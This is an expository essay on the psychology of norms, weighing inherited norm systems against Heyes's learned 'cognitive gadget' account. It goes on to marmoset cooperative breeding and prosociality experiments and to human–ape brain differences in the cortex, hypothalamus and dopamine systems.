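The word "norm" often covers two things, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews, Simon Fitzpatrick and Evan Westra separate in *Human and nonhuman norms*. A normative regularity is a pattern of behaviour that a community maintains by rewarding members who conform or discouraging those who don't. Norm psychology is the set of mental processes that lead individuals to take part in such patterns. A bus queue is a normative regularity, while a passenger's belief that queueing is obligatory belongs to norm psychology. Drinking a lot of water on a hot day is also common behaviour, but it isn't a normative regularity because social pressure doesn't maintain it.

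The definition is deliberately loose. Mormon crickets march in swarms and eat those that stray, so the march counts as a normative regularity. Westra and Andrews explain in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* that stricter definitions have stalled the debate about animals. Some researchers think following a norm requires having a rule in mind, and others think it requires a certain feeling or a shared goal, so an experiment that satisfied one camp would not persuade the others. The drawback of the loose definition is that two species could both have normative regularities without sharing any of the psychology.

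To compare the psychology, Andrews and her co-authors propose six dimensions, each with several levels.

| Dimension | Levels, from simplest to most demanding | Evidence in chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-following | Patterns that emerge from shared biology; learned habits; mental models of an action; sentence-like rules in thought; spoken rules | Habits and probably mental models; sentence-like rules are disputed |
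| Understanding behaviour | Prediction from surface cues; recognising goals and knowledge; attributing beliefs; beliefs about beliefs | Goals and knowledge, and possibly beliefs |
| Collective agency | Acting alone; coordinating for one's own ends; sharing a goal; identifying with a group | Coordination; researchers dispute whether group hunts involve a shared goal |
| Motivation | Immediate gain; exchange of favours; reputation; conforming for its own sake | Exchange of grooming; little sign of concern for reputation |
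| Punishment | By victims; by bystanders; by institutions | By victims; bystander punishment is disputed |
| Teaching | Tolerating some learners; rewarding correct behaviour; active teaching; schools | Tolerance of infants; anecdotes of mothers correcting their young |

Chimpanzees therefore overlap with people at the lower levels of every dimension, and much human norm-following may also happen at those levels. For example, a person can keep the customary distance in conversation out of habit, without ever having thought of it as a rule.

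Chimpanzees may conform for social reasons. Some immigrants switch from the tool material they grew up with to the local one, even when the local one is less efficient. One immigrant that adopted a local style of walking with crossed arms was better integrated than one that did not. But this compares only two animals, and the first may have adopted the walk because it was already accepted by the group.

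### The case for an inherited norm system

In 2006 Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit two mechanisms specialised for norms. An acquisition mechanism notices behaviour that seems to follow a norm, infers the rule and passes it on. An execution mechanism stores the rule, motivates the person to follow it, detects violations and motivates punishment. Genes build the machinery, and the local culture supplies the rules. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

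1. Norms exist in every human society, although their content differs.
2. They govern matters such as food, sex and status, which affect survival and reproduction.
3. Children follow and enforce norms at an early age, without needing to be taught how.
4. People comply with norms, and punish those who break them, even when they have nothing to gain.
5. Humans therefore inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms.

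Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich (2011) are among those who argue that norm psychology evolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes the idea that culture changed the conditions in which humans evolved. Once groups lived by learned rules, people who quickly worked out the local ones could join in finding food, raising children and dealing with outsiders. Natural selection would then have favoured minds that were good at learning rules.

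Michael Tomasello also thinks that people inherit something special, but he thinks humans evolved "shared intentionality", the ability and motivation to pursue goals together as a "we", rather than a system dedicated to norms. In his account, children first feel obliged to play their part in a joint activity, and later to do what the whole group expects.

### Children who correct a puppet

Some of the best evidence that young children enforce norms comes from experiments with puppets. A child watches an adult do something with an object, then sees a puppet use it differently. Three-year-olds often object, with remarks such as "No, it does not go like this!" In a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt and colleagues, they did so after seeing the adult act only once, with no sign that the action was a rule. In 2019 Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Tomasello reported that even 18-month-olds corrected such departures.

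The puppet's mistake doesn't harm the child, so the protest looks like enforcement without self-interest. But the child also gives up almost nothing by protesting, which makes it weaker evidence of a drive to punish than six-year-olds' willingness to give up their own resources to do so. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023), who ran many of these studies, report that whether children protest depends on the rule-breaker's group, whether the players agreed on the rule and whether the rule-breaker acted by choice.

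Children take longer to adopt the norms that distinguish their own society from others. In 2013 Bailey House and colleagues reported on the choices of 326 children aged 3 to 14 in six societies. When generosity required a sacrifice, children in all six became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as the children came to behave more like the adults around them. When generosity required no sacrifice, it increased with age in all six societies.

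House and others then studied eight societies and reported in 2020 that children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly in all of them. It grew in middle childhood, just as differences in generosity between the societies were appearing. They concluded that people everywhere develop the same psychology for responding to norms. This is probably the best cross-cultural evidence for the nativist view. But adults in all eight societies presumably praise, scold and talk about how to behave, and this similar experience, or the general growth of self-control, might produce a similar timetable.

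### Heyes's alternative

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023) argues that children build their norm psychology from more general abilities. She starts from three kinds of behaviour. Compliance is behaving in ways the group approves of, enforcement is reacting positively or negatively to what others do, and commentary is saying what people ought to do.

A toddler who hands over a toy may get a hug, and so learn to give in the same way it learns to reach for things it wants. It can also learn by watching another child get the hug. With repetition, giving becomes a habit. It may also start to feel good because smiles have so often accompanied it, and the child will then give even when no reward is likely. This matters to Heyes's argument because it would let ordinary learning produce behaviour that looks selfless.

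Enforcement could be simpler still. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and often find unexpected events unpleasant. A child who sees a puppet do something unexpected may therefore feel uneasy and become unfriendly towards it. The child has also learned that saying "No!" or "Stop!" changes what others do, so it may protest. This discourages rule-breaking even if the child has no rule in mind.

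Commentary requires language and an idea of what other people expect. Heyes thinks children develop this kind of thinking gradually, through conversation and watching others. She calls the result a "cognitive gadget", a specialised mental skill that people pass on through culture, as they do reading. In her account, genes contribute stronger versions of abilities found in other animals, including attention to faces and voices, sensitivity to social rewards, learning, and memory.

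She cites evidence that the brain treats agreement with other people as a reward. When people rate faces or music and then learn that others agree, their reward system becomes active. A 2022 study by Rybicki and colleagues found that learning what a group prefers relies on the same dopamine mechanisms as learning which of two boxes pays more. These experiments concern shared tastes, though, and people can learn that a song is popular without thinking that anyone ought to like it.

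Some evidence also suggests that children learn to reason about norms from other people. Children whose parents use more words such as "must" and "should" tend to use more of them too. Conversations in which parents draw out a child's opinion predict better moral reasoning between the ages of 10 and 15. But parents also pass on genes, so correlations within families cannot show how much children learn from conversation.

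### Testing the nativist premises

Heyes accepts most of the facts that nativists cite but doubts that they show norm psychology is inherited. Societies face similar problems of cooperation, and people everywhere have the same general learning abilities, so different societies could have invented norms separately, much as species can evolve similar traits by convergence. The importance of norms is even weaker evidence, since reading is also important but is far too recent to have its own inherited mechanism.

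Early development would be good evidence that norm psychology is inherited if children knew more about norms than they could have learned. Noam Chomsky used this "poverty of the stimulus" argument to claim that children inherit a capacity for language. Heyes points out that nativists have rarely tried to show the same for norms. Parents reveal their attitudes in casual remarks and emotional reactions, and adults in many societies teach infants to share. She makes a fair case that the information is available, but no one has yet shown that children learn from it in the way she describes.

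Heyes agrees that people sometimes comply and punish for no external reward. But concern for reputation may explain some of the punishment in laboratory games, and in everyday life, bystanders in Western countries seldom punish at a cost to themselves when nobody is watching. The pleasure of hurting an offender could also be evolutionarily old, since rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight another animal. However, an appetite for fighting is much less selective than a wish to punish a particular wrongdoer, so the rodent evidence supports this idea only in part.

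Her most direct evidence against a dedicated norm system is that people confuse what is common with what is right. A system that dealt only with rules should not be so easily influenced by how common a behaviour is. In a 2017 study by Roberts and colleagues, children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music. They then disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, giving explanations such as "that's not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries also found questionable behaviour more justifiable when they thought it was common.

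A nativist could reply that frequency was a useful clue among our ancestors, because what everyone did was often what the group required. Heyes says this reply needs evidence about when the mistake would have been worth making. Without that evidence, the confusion fits her account better, although it does not rule out an inherited system that uses frequency as one of its cues.

### The commentaries and Heyes's reply

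In a short commentary on Heyes's article, Schmidt and colleagues took a position between hers and the nativists'. They agree with her that there is no innate system specifically for norms, but think that infants start with more than a liking for rewards and familiar things. Many of the puppet studies ensured that the puppet's action was no less familiar than the correct one. If children protest only when a rule applies, surprise cannot be the whole explanation.

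In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), Heyes accepts that many studies controlled for familiarity, but says that the researchers seldom designed experiments in which their theory and a simpler one predicted different results. Her demand for such experiments is reasonable, but selective protest is still a problem for the simplest version of her account. She would have to explain it by what children had learned about particular people and situations.

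In their commentary *Normative expectations in Human and Non-Human Animals*, Monsó and Moore ask which animals count as normative. If compliance and enforcement are enough, many species might qualify. If commentary is also necessary, the definition excludes animals without language. They mention female fruit flies, which copy one another's choice of mates and so create local traditions. Heyes answers that compliance and enforcement are both necessary and together sufficient, so an animal could have norms of this simpler kind. By that standard, the flies would qualify only if other flies rewarded or punished them for their choices.

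Monsó and Moore also point out that "I do not like your behaviour" differs from "Your behaviour is inappropriate". The second appeals to a standard beyond the speaker's own taste, and Heyes has not explained how people came to talk this way. She concedes that her account needs a model of how hearing such language changes children's thinking. This is a serious gap, since commentary is the part of norm psychology that she thinks only humans have.

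Two other commentators thought Heyes had neglected feelings such as the sense of obligation (Birch, 2023, *Affect is at the heart of norm psychology*; Theriault, 2023, *"I Should" Versus "I Want To"*). Heyes agrees that she said little about them. She suspects that the pressure to follow a norm may be no more than a general discomfort at being torn between two options, like not knowing whether to switch queues in a supermarket. Nobody has established whether people in all cultures experience obligation as a distinct feeling.

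The philosopher Kim Sterelny questioned whether the learned part is a specialised skill, since people might reason about norms the same way they reason about everything else. Heyes admits that he may be right. Her view that people reason about norms in a distinctive way rests partly on reasoning experiments with Western participants, which specialists still dispute.

Others have objected that if a learned skill was useful for long enough, natural selection should have made it innate. Heyes replies with the example of fear of snakes. Snakes attract attention more readily than flowers do, but people seem to learn to fear both by the same process. She infers that evolution tends to change what people notice and want, not how they learn. It is unknown whether this is also true of norms, and a few cases of animal and human learning are a narrow basis for a general rule.

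### What each view requires of a specification

If the nativists are right, a specification has to describe the norm system. That includes the cues that mark an action as following a norm, the computation that turns a few examples into a rule and determines whom it applies to, and the resulting urges to comply and to punish. Sripada and Stich name these parts but don't explain in detail how any of them works, and nobody has linked them to particular cells. Learned rules would almost certainly be stored in the cortex. If the cortex also contained inherited machinery for processing them, that would conflict with Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch.

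Heyes proposes a much shorter list of innate parts, including attention to faces and voices, pleasure in smiles and hugs, and discomfort at the unexpected. These have counterparts in other animals, so animal research could help describe them. But an engineer who copied only these drives would not reproduce human norms, because the rest comes from growing up among people who praise, scold and argue about what is right. Heyes also warns that the simple processes will enforce any behaviour that is common and has been rewarded, whether or not it benefits anyone.

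Byrnes proposes a drive to be liked and admired, which falls between these two views. The drive is not specific to norms, and people learn from experience what wins approval. It is more than a liking for smiles, because he thinks thoughts can also trigger it. A child might share a toy when no adult is around because imagining her mother's approval is pleasant. Heyes would explain the same act by habit, and Sripada and Stich by a built-in motive to comply with norms.

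A drive for approval more easily explains why people follow norms than why they enforce them. Adults may punish because they want a good reputation or dislike the offender, but neither motive explains very well why a toddler would correct a puppet, unless the toddler expects an adult to be pleased.

### Experiments that would tell the views apart

Heyes suggests two changes to the puppet experiments that would test whether general learning drives children's protests. If it does, protests should become rarer when the puppet's "wrong" action is made as familiar as the adult's. Children rewarded beforehand for doing the opposite of what an adult does should also start to object when the puppet copies the adult correctly. If children are instead applying a rule they think everyone shares, neither change should matter much.

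A further version could test whether children enforce norms to win approval. Some children would correct the puppet in front of an adult they like, and others in front of a stranger, with the adult reacting coolly each time. If children protest to win approval, their protests should fall more in front of the liked adult. A built-in urge to enforce norms should depend less on who is watching, although fear of annoying an adult could hide it. Recording protests when children believe no one else can see or hear them would help separate the two explanations.

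Brain scans are less likely to settle whether norm psychology is inherited or learned. One commentary on Heyes's article reported that people can use the same learning process for social and non-social information even though the brain areas involved partly differ. Finding a brain area that responds only to norms would therefore not prove that people process norms with a separate computation.

Comparisons between children may be more useful. Heyes cites evidence that Chinese children begin at about age 3, and German children at about age 5, to favour individuals they have seen helping others. Studies could follow children in several societies and record how much praise, correction and talk about rules each child receives. If those differences predicted when children began to enforce norms, even among adopted children, who do not share their parents' genes, learning would be the better explanation.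 If children developed on the same schedule despite very different upbringings, that would support the nativists.

Evidence is missing on how animals treat individuals that do not conform. Researchers have taught neighbouring groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either pink or blue corn, and monkeys that moved between groups switched to the local colour even though both were available. If residents groomed newcomers that switched, or threatened those that did not, the preference would count as a norm by Heyes's standard, even if no monkey had a rule in mind. If residents treated newcomers the same whether or not they switched, the newcomers were probably just copying what the others ate.

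## Cooperative breeding and prosociality in marmosets

Heyes attributes toddlers' habit of handing over toys to the smiles and hugs that follow. Children may also inherit some readiness to give, and the common marmoset is the best-known animal candidate for such a trait. A marmoset with food will often hold it, call the young and wait for them to take it. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, captive marmosets may share up to 80% of the items they obtain in food-sharing tests, although this includes letting infants help themselves.

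Researchers use the term "proactive prosociality" for help that an animal gives on its own initiative, without a request or any direct gain. Other kinds of help can look much the same.

| Kind of help | What prompts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive prosociality | The helper's own initiative | A marmoset calls an infant over to share its food |
| Reactive helping | A request or a visible sign of need | A chimpanzee hands a person an object they are reaching for |
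| Reciprocity | A past favour, or the prospect of one | Vervet monkeys groom a groupmate that provides food |

An animal could show sharing, helping or comforting without showing the other two. Even in children, these behaviors develop at different ages and seem to depend on different brain mechanisms.

### The cooperative breeding hypothesis

In cooperative breeding, individuals other than the parents regularly help raise the young. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* reports that it occurs in 9% of bird species and perhaps 3% of mammals. Among primates, such helpers provide a large share of the food only in humans and in the callitrichids, the family of marmosets and tamarins. Other great ape mothers raise their young almost alone. In human societies, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of the care after early infancy, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution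 of Human Cooperation*.

A marmoset that carries its younger siblings is not raising offspring of its own, so its help needs an evolutionary explanation. Kin selection offers one. Helping a relative can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains and *c* is the number the helper loses. For full siblings *r* is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Helpers may also gain directly if the group tolerates them only as long as they work.

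The formula explains why helping might evolve, but not what motivates an animal to help. According to Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik, Charles Snowdon suggested in 2001 that cooperative breeding improves social skills in monkeys, and the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy developed a similar argument for humans. In their own version, shared care works only if helpers look for chances to feed the young, so natural selection favoured animals that wanted to give. That motive could then extend beyond relatives. *Evolutionary Origins of Morality* (2018), a review by Burkart and colleagues, reports that marmosets give food to unrelated group members and even to strangers who might join the group, while chimpanzee mothers do not spontaneously offer food to their own young.

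The review suggests that human ancestors began sharing child care when they moved into the savannah, where food was scattered or underground and mothers struggled to feed their children without help. If macaques and chimpanzees lack proactive prosociality, it probably evolved separately in marmosets and humans.

### The group service experiment

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested this idea on 24 groups from 15 primate species. The species were two lemurs, seven South and Central American monkeys, two macaques, two gibbons, chimpanzees and humans, represented by three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich.

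The apparatus was a board on sloping rails outside the cage. An animal could pull the board closer by a handle, but the board slid away as soon as the animal let go. In training, the food sat beside the handle, so the animal could hold on with one hand and eat with the other. In the test, the food was more than two arm's lengths from the handle, so an animal that pulled could feed a groupmate but not itself.

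Each group had five test sessions and five control sessions in which the far bowl was empty. Each session had 70 of these trials and another 14 in which an animal could feed itself, to check that it was still interested. A group's score was the percentage of trials in the last two test sessions in which food reached a groupmate. The researchers counted only givers that had pulled significantly more often in test sessions than in control sessions.

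Groups that kept giving then did the same task with a fine mesh over the far bowl, so that nobody could eat the food. Animals that pulled only because the sight of food excited them should have kept pulling, while those that wanted to feed others should have pulled less and less.

The team fitted a statistical model for shared infant care and one for each of the other possible explanations. The table shows how much worse each of the other models did than the shared-care model, measured by AICc, which penalises complicated models.

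| Predictor of giving | Gap without humans | Gap with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Shared infant care | 0 | 0 |
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Tolerance around food | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

A model that trails the best one by Δ has exp(−Δ/2) times its support, which is about 1/3,000 for pair bonds, the next-best predictor. Brain size was a worse predictor than pair bonds, and species with larger brains tended to give less. The children's score was only 0.85 standard deviations from the line fitted to the other primates. Burkart and colleagues concluded that shared infant care is enough to explain how human generosity began, without any process unique to humans.

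If pair bonds drove the giving, breeding partners should have fed each other most. In one marmoset group the researchers analysed, partners fed each other less often than expected by chance. Lion tamarins did favour their partners, but when the researchers removed the breeding female for a session, the others still gave food in 90% of trials, compared with 98.6% before.

The children's result is harder to interpret. Their teachers were out of the room, but their classmates could see who pulled the handle, and five-year-olds in Engelmann's experiment stole less when another child was watching. Children in Zurich have also been told a lot about sharing. They could have matched the pattern for reasons unrelated to the marmosets' motive.

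### Objections and replies

The comparison covers 15 species but has fewer independent cases. Marmosets, cottontop tamarins and lion tamarins inherited cooperative breeding from one callitrichid ancestor, so they count as a single origin. Callitrichids are also small and usually have twins, and either trait might affect prosociality. Cooperative breeding evolved separately in humans, but the human case is the one the hypothesis is supposed to explain.

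Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016) object in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* that the measure of shared care counts fathers as well as helpers. Owl monkey and titi monkey fathers do much of the caring, so a link between shared care and giving is weak evidence about helpers in particular. Thornton and colleagues see no reason why helpers would need motives that parents do not already have.

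Thornton and colleagues also doubt that the experiment reflects natural behaviour. In the wild, adult callitrichids rarely transfer food to one another except when the dominant female steals it. Most sharing is with the young, who beg, and adults often resist. Burkart and van Schaik had replied to an earlier critique that about 10% of food donations in captive marmosets are between adults, but Thornton and colleagues could not find this figure in the source given for it. The rarity of giving in the wild is a serious problem for the claim that adults habitually provide for one another. It is weaker evidence against a motive to do so, since healthy adults can usually find their own food.

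Thornton and McAuliffe (2015), in *Cognitive consequences of cooperative breeding?*, questioned the idea that cooperative breeding favours better social thinking. Burkart and van Schaik conceded that cooperative breeding poses no special mental challenge. They now argue that helpers' tolerance and generosity let animals make better use of abilities they already have, and that help with infants may sometimes free energy for larger brains. Thornton and colleagues reply that callitrichids have small brains for their size after at least 20 million years of separate evolution. Burkart and van Schaik's concession does little to weaken the claim about giving, which concerns motives more than intelligence.

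Results from other cooperative breeders are mixed. In *Cooperatively breeding cottontop tamarins (Saguinus oedipus) do not donate rewards*, tamarins showed no preference for feeding their long-term mates, and gave less when the mate showed interest in the food. But Cronin, Schroeder and Snowdon (2010), in *Prosocial behaviour emerges independent of reciprocity in cottontop tamarins*, reported that the same species does help, whether or not the partner reciprocates. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists meerkats, another cooperative breeder, among the species that failed such tests, and azure-winged magpies among those that passed.

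The experiments differ so much that a success or a failure could result from the task. Burkart and colleagues used one procedure for every species to avoid this problem, but they tested only one group in 11 of the 15 species.

### Macaques and chimpanzees that give

*Prosociality in a despotic society* (Bhattacharjee, Cousin and colleagues, 2023) shows how misleading results from a single group can be. A captive group of Japanese macaques had scored zero on the group service test. The researchers gave essentially the same test to a group of about 170 that roams a wooded enclosure in Austria. Twenty-five took part, and the nine that the researchers classed as prosocial fed others in 68.8% of trials, a rate comparable to that of cooperative breeders. On average, each gave food 3.68 times to a relative and 0.32 times to a non-relative.

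The researchers used a lenient criterion, counting a macaque as prosocial if it pressed the handle significantly more often in the test than in at least one of two control conditions. Only three animals passed both comparisons. The group as a whole still pressed in 88% of test trials and about 35% of control trials, which means many animals pressed because a groupmate could eat. The researchers suggest that any kind of mutual dependence, including alliances in fights over rank, can favour giving.

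Chimpanzee groups also differ in prosociality. In *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2021) gave three groups at a Zambian sanctuary a button that released juice from a distant fountain. The chimpanzees pushed it more when groupmates could drink the juice than when it flowed outside the enclosure, and one group gave significantly more than the other two. About a third of the time, the pusher then headed for the fountain, so some pushes were probably attempts to get a drink. Verspeek, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2022), in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality*, found no giving in the group service test.

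If macaques and chimpanzees do sometimes give to others without being asked, the common ancestor they share with humans and marmosets may have had a weak motive to do so. Shared infant care would then have strengthened that motive separately in the human and marmoset lineages. Only its strength would be convergent, and the neural circuit behind it could be homologous.

### Limits of marmoset generosity

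Marmosets do not seem to give unasked for the sake of reputation. Burkart's group found that helpers offered more food when alone with an infant than in front of the family. *Evolutionary Origins of Morality* compares this with people's tendency to leave a task to others when others are present. The result is useful for anyone trying to separate unasked giving from a wish for esteem in humans.

Other findings make marmosets look less selfless. Burkart co-authored a 2013 study reporting that marmosets, like chimpanzees and bonobos, prefer to feed alone. *Ecological factors affecting prosociality in marmoset monkeys* notes recent work indicating that food sharing also varies with an animal's immediate condition.

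Carrying infants may also bring a reward. Shinozuka, Yano-Nashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *A calcitonin receptor-expressing subregion of the medial preoptic area*, observed captive families and found that carriers ate and moved less but received more grooming. In their food-transfer tests, juveniles begged more from adults that shared less, probably because they kept begging until they got something.

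### What marmosets offer neuroscience

Researchers can house a whole marmoset family in connected cages and observe how parents, older siblings and infants interact. Marmosets call often, and in 2013 Daniel Takahashi, Darshana Narayanan and Asif Ghazanfar reported that those out of sight of each other take turns calling, waiting about five seconds before replying. Researchers can also scan the brains of awake marmosets while the animals watch videos of other marmosets playing or grooming. In 2009 Erika Sasaki and colleagues produced the first marmosets that passed an inserted gene to their offspring, although genetic methods remain far more advanced in mice.

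Work on infant care builds on strong evidence from rodents. The medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus is essential for parental behaviour in rats, mice, hamsters and several other mammals. In mice, the crucial cells lie in its central part and carry the calcitonin receptor, a protein that in the brain responds mainly to the hormone amylin. Silencing these cells makes females much slower to retrieve stray pups, and activating them stops inexperienced males from killing pups.

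Shinozuka and colleagues looked for the same cells in marmosets. In one marmoset that had just cared for an infant, 28.7% of the cells with the receptor showed signs of recent activity, compared with 4.1% in one that had not. They then tested older siblings, since experiments on the parents would have broken up the families. An infant called from a basket in a separate cage, and the researchers timed how long the sibling took to go in and pick it up. They also recorded how often the sibling then tried to get rid of the infant by biting it or rubbing it off.

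The team first tried to silence the region with a virus, but this had too little effect, so they injected a toxin that kills neurons. Six siblings received it in both sides of the region, and six others received it in the nearby posterior septum for comparison. The injections destroyed 68% of the target region on average. Siblings with this damage still went to the crying infant as quickly as before, but they rejected it sooner and more often, and carried it much less, both in the test and at home. Their health and most other social behaviour did not change. Damage to the septum had a much smaller effect.

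The result is good evidence that this region helps marmosets tolerate the burden of an infant. It is weaker evidence for the role of the cells with the receptor, because the toxin also kills neighbouring cells without it. Unlike the marmosets, mice are slower to approach infants when these cells are silenced. The researchers suggest that the toxin may have spared a slightly different area that controls approach, or that marmosets also approach because an infant's cries are unpleasant.

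### Infant care and human helping

Mice, marmosets and probably humans inherited the medial preoptic area and some of its role in infant care. Marmosets are a valuable model because they are primates whose fathers and older siblings also use this area when they help care for infants. This fits Thornton's view that helpers rely on the same mechanisms as parents.

The marmoset work identifies a trigger for infant care, the infant's cries, and an output, carrying, which can fail while approach remains intact. It also gives some idea of the strength of the response, since each caregiver was fairly consistent from one infant to the next. Siblings picked infants up faster after their first week of practice, so experience affects at least the skill. The computation linking the cries to carrying is still unknown. Byrnes's best guess is that the social attention reflex is in the medial preoptic area,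 but marmosets with damage to a subregion of it still noticed and approached the infant, so that subregion is probably not essential for the reflex.

None of this yet explains why one adult feeds another. To find out whether infant care and feeding other adults are connected, researchers could silence the same cells in adult marmosets and repeat the group service test. If the animals rejected infants but still fed other adults, the infant-care circuit would be a poor guide to human generosity. If they stopped both caring for infants and feeding adults, the circuit would be worth studying in people, although humans evolved shared care independently and may use other cells when helping adults.

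## Whether human social novelty lies in the cortex or in the hypothalamus and brainstem

If shared infant care made human ancestors more willing to give, it did so by changing their brains. The change could have been in the medial preoptic area, which helps mammals put up with infants, or in the cortex, the part of the brain in which people differ most obviously from other apes. The same choice arises for anything new in human shame, prestige or norm-following. There are three main possibilities, and more than one could be true:

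- **Larger cortex:** people have the same social drives as other apes, but a bigger cortex learns more from them.
- **Altered drives:** evolution changed the drives themselves, through changes in the hypothalamus and brainstem.
- **Changed links:** the cortex and the drives work much as before, but signals between them are stronger, weaker or differently routed. The supply of dopamine to the striatum is the most studied example.

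The table shows what each would lead us to expect.

| Evidence | Larger cortex | Altered drives | Changed links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | Expanded cortical areas; deep cell groups like a chimpanzee's | New, lost or resized cell groups in the hypothalamus or brainstem | Different density or targets of the fibres between the two |
| Development | Newborn humans and chimpanzees react alike and diverge as they learn | Differences before much learning, or at a set age | Differences that appear as the connections mature |
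| Lesions | Early cortical damage removes what is distinctively human | Damage to a small deep nucleus removes one motive and spares understanding | Cutting a pathway leaves understanding and basic reactions but separates them |
| Genes | Human-specific changes mostly in cortical cells | Human-specific changes in hypothalamic and brainstem cells | Changes in the cells that send or receive the signals |

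### What a larger cortex could explain

Some parts of the human brain grew more than others during evolution. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (Blostein, Devenyi and colleagues, 2026) compared average brain scans of the two species. By volume, the human brain was 3.71 times as large as the chimpanzee brain, but the human striatum was only 1.97 times as large. The striatum therefore takes up about half as large a share of the human brain as of the chimpanzee brain. Most of the extra volume must be in the cortex, the white matter beneath it and the cerebellum.

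Some parts of the cortex also grew more than others. According to *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network*, much of the frontal lobe, parts of the temporal lobe and the temporoparietal junction take up a larger share of the brain in humans than in chimpanzees or macaques. The temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, becomes active when people work out what someone else believes. Researchers still disagree about how unusual the human frontal lobe is in size. Robert Barton and Chris Venditti argued in 2013 that it is no larger than expected for an ape with a brain that big. Chad Donahue and colleagues estimated in 2018 that prefrontal grey matter makes up about 1.2 times as large a share of the cortex in humans as in chimpanzees.

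A cortical area could also be new in humans, which would matter more than its size. *Face Patch Resting State Networks Link Face Processing to Social Cognition* describes three views of the temporoparietal junction: monkeys have no counterpart, the counterpart lies in the parietal lobe, or it lies towards the back of a long groove in the temporal lobe. In 2013, Rogier Mars and colleagues measured how activity in the human area rises and falls with activity in cortical areas that both species have, then searched the macaque brain for the spot with the most similar pattern. The best match was in the middle part of the upper temporal cortex, a region that responds to faces. They suggested that the areas macaques use to process faces and those people use to think about other people's beliefs might have developed from the same precursor.

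In 2014, Franz-Xaver Neubert, Mars and others compared the connections of areas in the lower part of the human frontal lobe with those in macaques. They found macaque counterparts for 11 of the 12 human areas, all except one at the side of the frontal pole, the very front of the brain. Similar connections do not guarantee homology, and the method relies on areas that researchers have already matched between species. Still, the results suggest that evolution mostly extended old social areas, which fits the larger-cortex hypothesis.

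But a larger cortex should help with all kinds of learning, and children's early advantage over apes is mainly social. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tasks to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but children did roughly twice as well on social tasks such as following a pointing hand or copying a solution. Something seems to direct children's learning towards other people, perhaps a stronger drive, or perhaps two years among adults who talk, point and teach, which the captive apes had not had to the same degree. The experimenters were also human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

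### Dopamine and the striatum

The best evidence for a chemical difference comes from the striatum. In *A neurochemical hypothesis for the origin of hominids*, Raghanti, Edler and colleagues (2018) found that humans have more dopamine, serotonin and neuropeptide Y there than other primates do, and less acetylcholine. According to Scientific American, the samples came from humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, baboons and monkeys that died of natural causes. Raghanti and colleagues propose that this mixture makes people more sensitive to social cues and so encourages conformity, empathy and altruism. They think an early form of it appeared in the first members of the human line, at about the time they began walking upright and lost their large canine teeth, and that it favoured pair bonds and food sharing.

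Brain chemistry does not fossilise, so nobody can check the date. The argument also assumes that a pattern among individuals explains a difference between species. In some studies, people or animals with more dopamine activity in the striatum respond more to outside cues, but chimpanzees and humans differ in many other ways that could affect conformity.

A related study, *The nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum exhibit greater dopaminergic innervation in humans* (Hirter, Miller and colleagues, 2021), examined these two parts of the reward system in 50 primates. The researchers stained brain tissue for an enzyme needed to make dopamine, then divided the length of stained fibre by the number of neurons in the same volume. Humans had the most fibre per neuron in both regions, but the sample included only six human brains. Neurons also tend to be sparser in bigger brains, so the ratio could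 be higher in humans even if the fibres were no denser.

In Byrnes's terms, the dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens run from the Steering Subsystem to the Learning Subsystem, so extra fibres would change the connection between the two. A denser supply might strengthen learning from every reward, including food. It would not by itself make approval more rewarding than food, so the hypothesis of Raghanti and colleagues needs a further reason why the effect would be mainly social.

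Some dopamine may also come from cells within the striatum and cortex. Sousa, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular and Cellular Reorganization of Neural Circuits in the Human Lineage*, measured gene activity in 16 brain regions of humans, chimpanzees and macaques. Two genes for making dopamine were more active in the human striatum. The researchers then counted neurons containing one of the enzymes, tyrosine hydroxylase, in 45 brains from nine primate species, and humans had the most in the striatum. Cultures of such cells grown from human stem cells produced dopamine. However, the genes for three dopamine receptors were less active in the human striatum than in that of chimpanzees or macaques. More dopamine and fewer receptors might partly cancel out, so the net effect on behaviour is hard to predict.

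Humans, monkeys and orangutans have these neurons in the cortex, but gorillas, chimpanzees and bonobos do not. The common ancestor of gorillas, chimpanzees and humans may have lost them and the human line regained them, or the gorilla line and the chimpanzee–bonobo line may have lost them separately. Both explanations require two changes, so parsimony does not favor either. If the losses were separate, these cortical cells are an old primate feature that humans kept.

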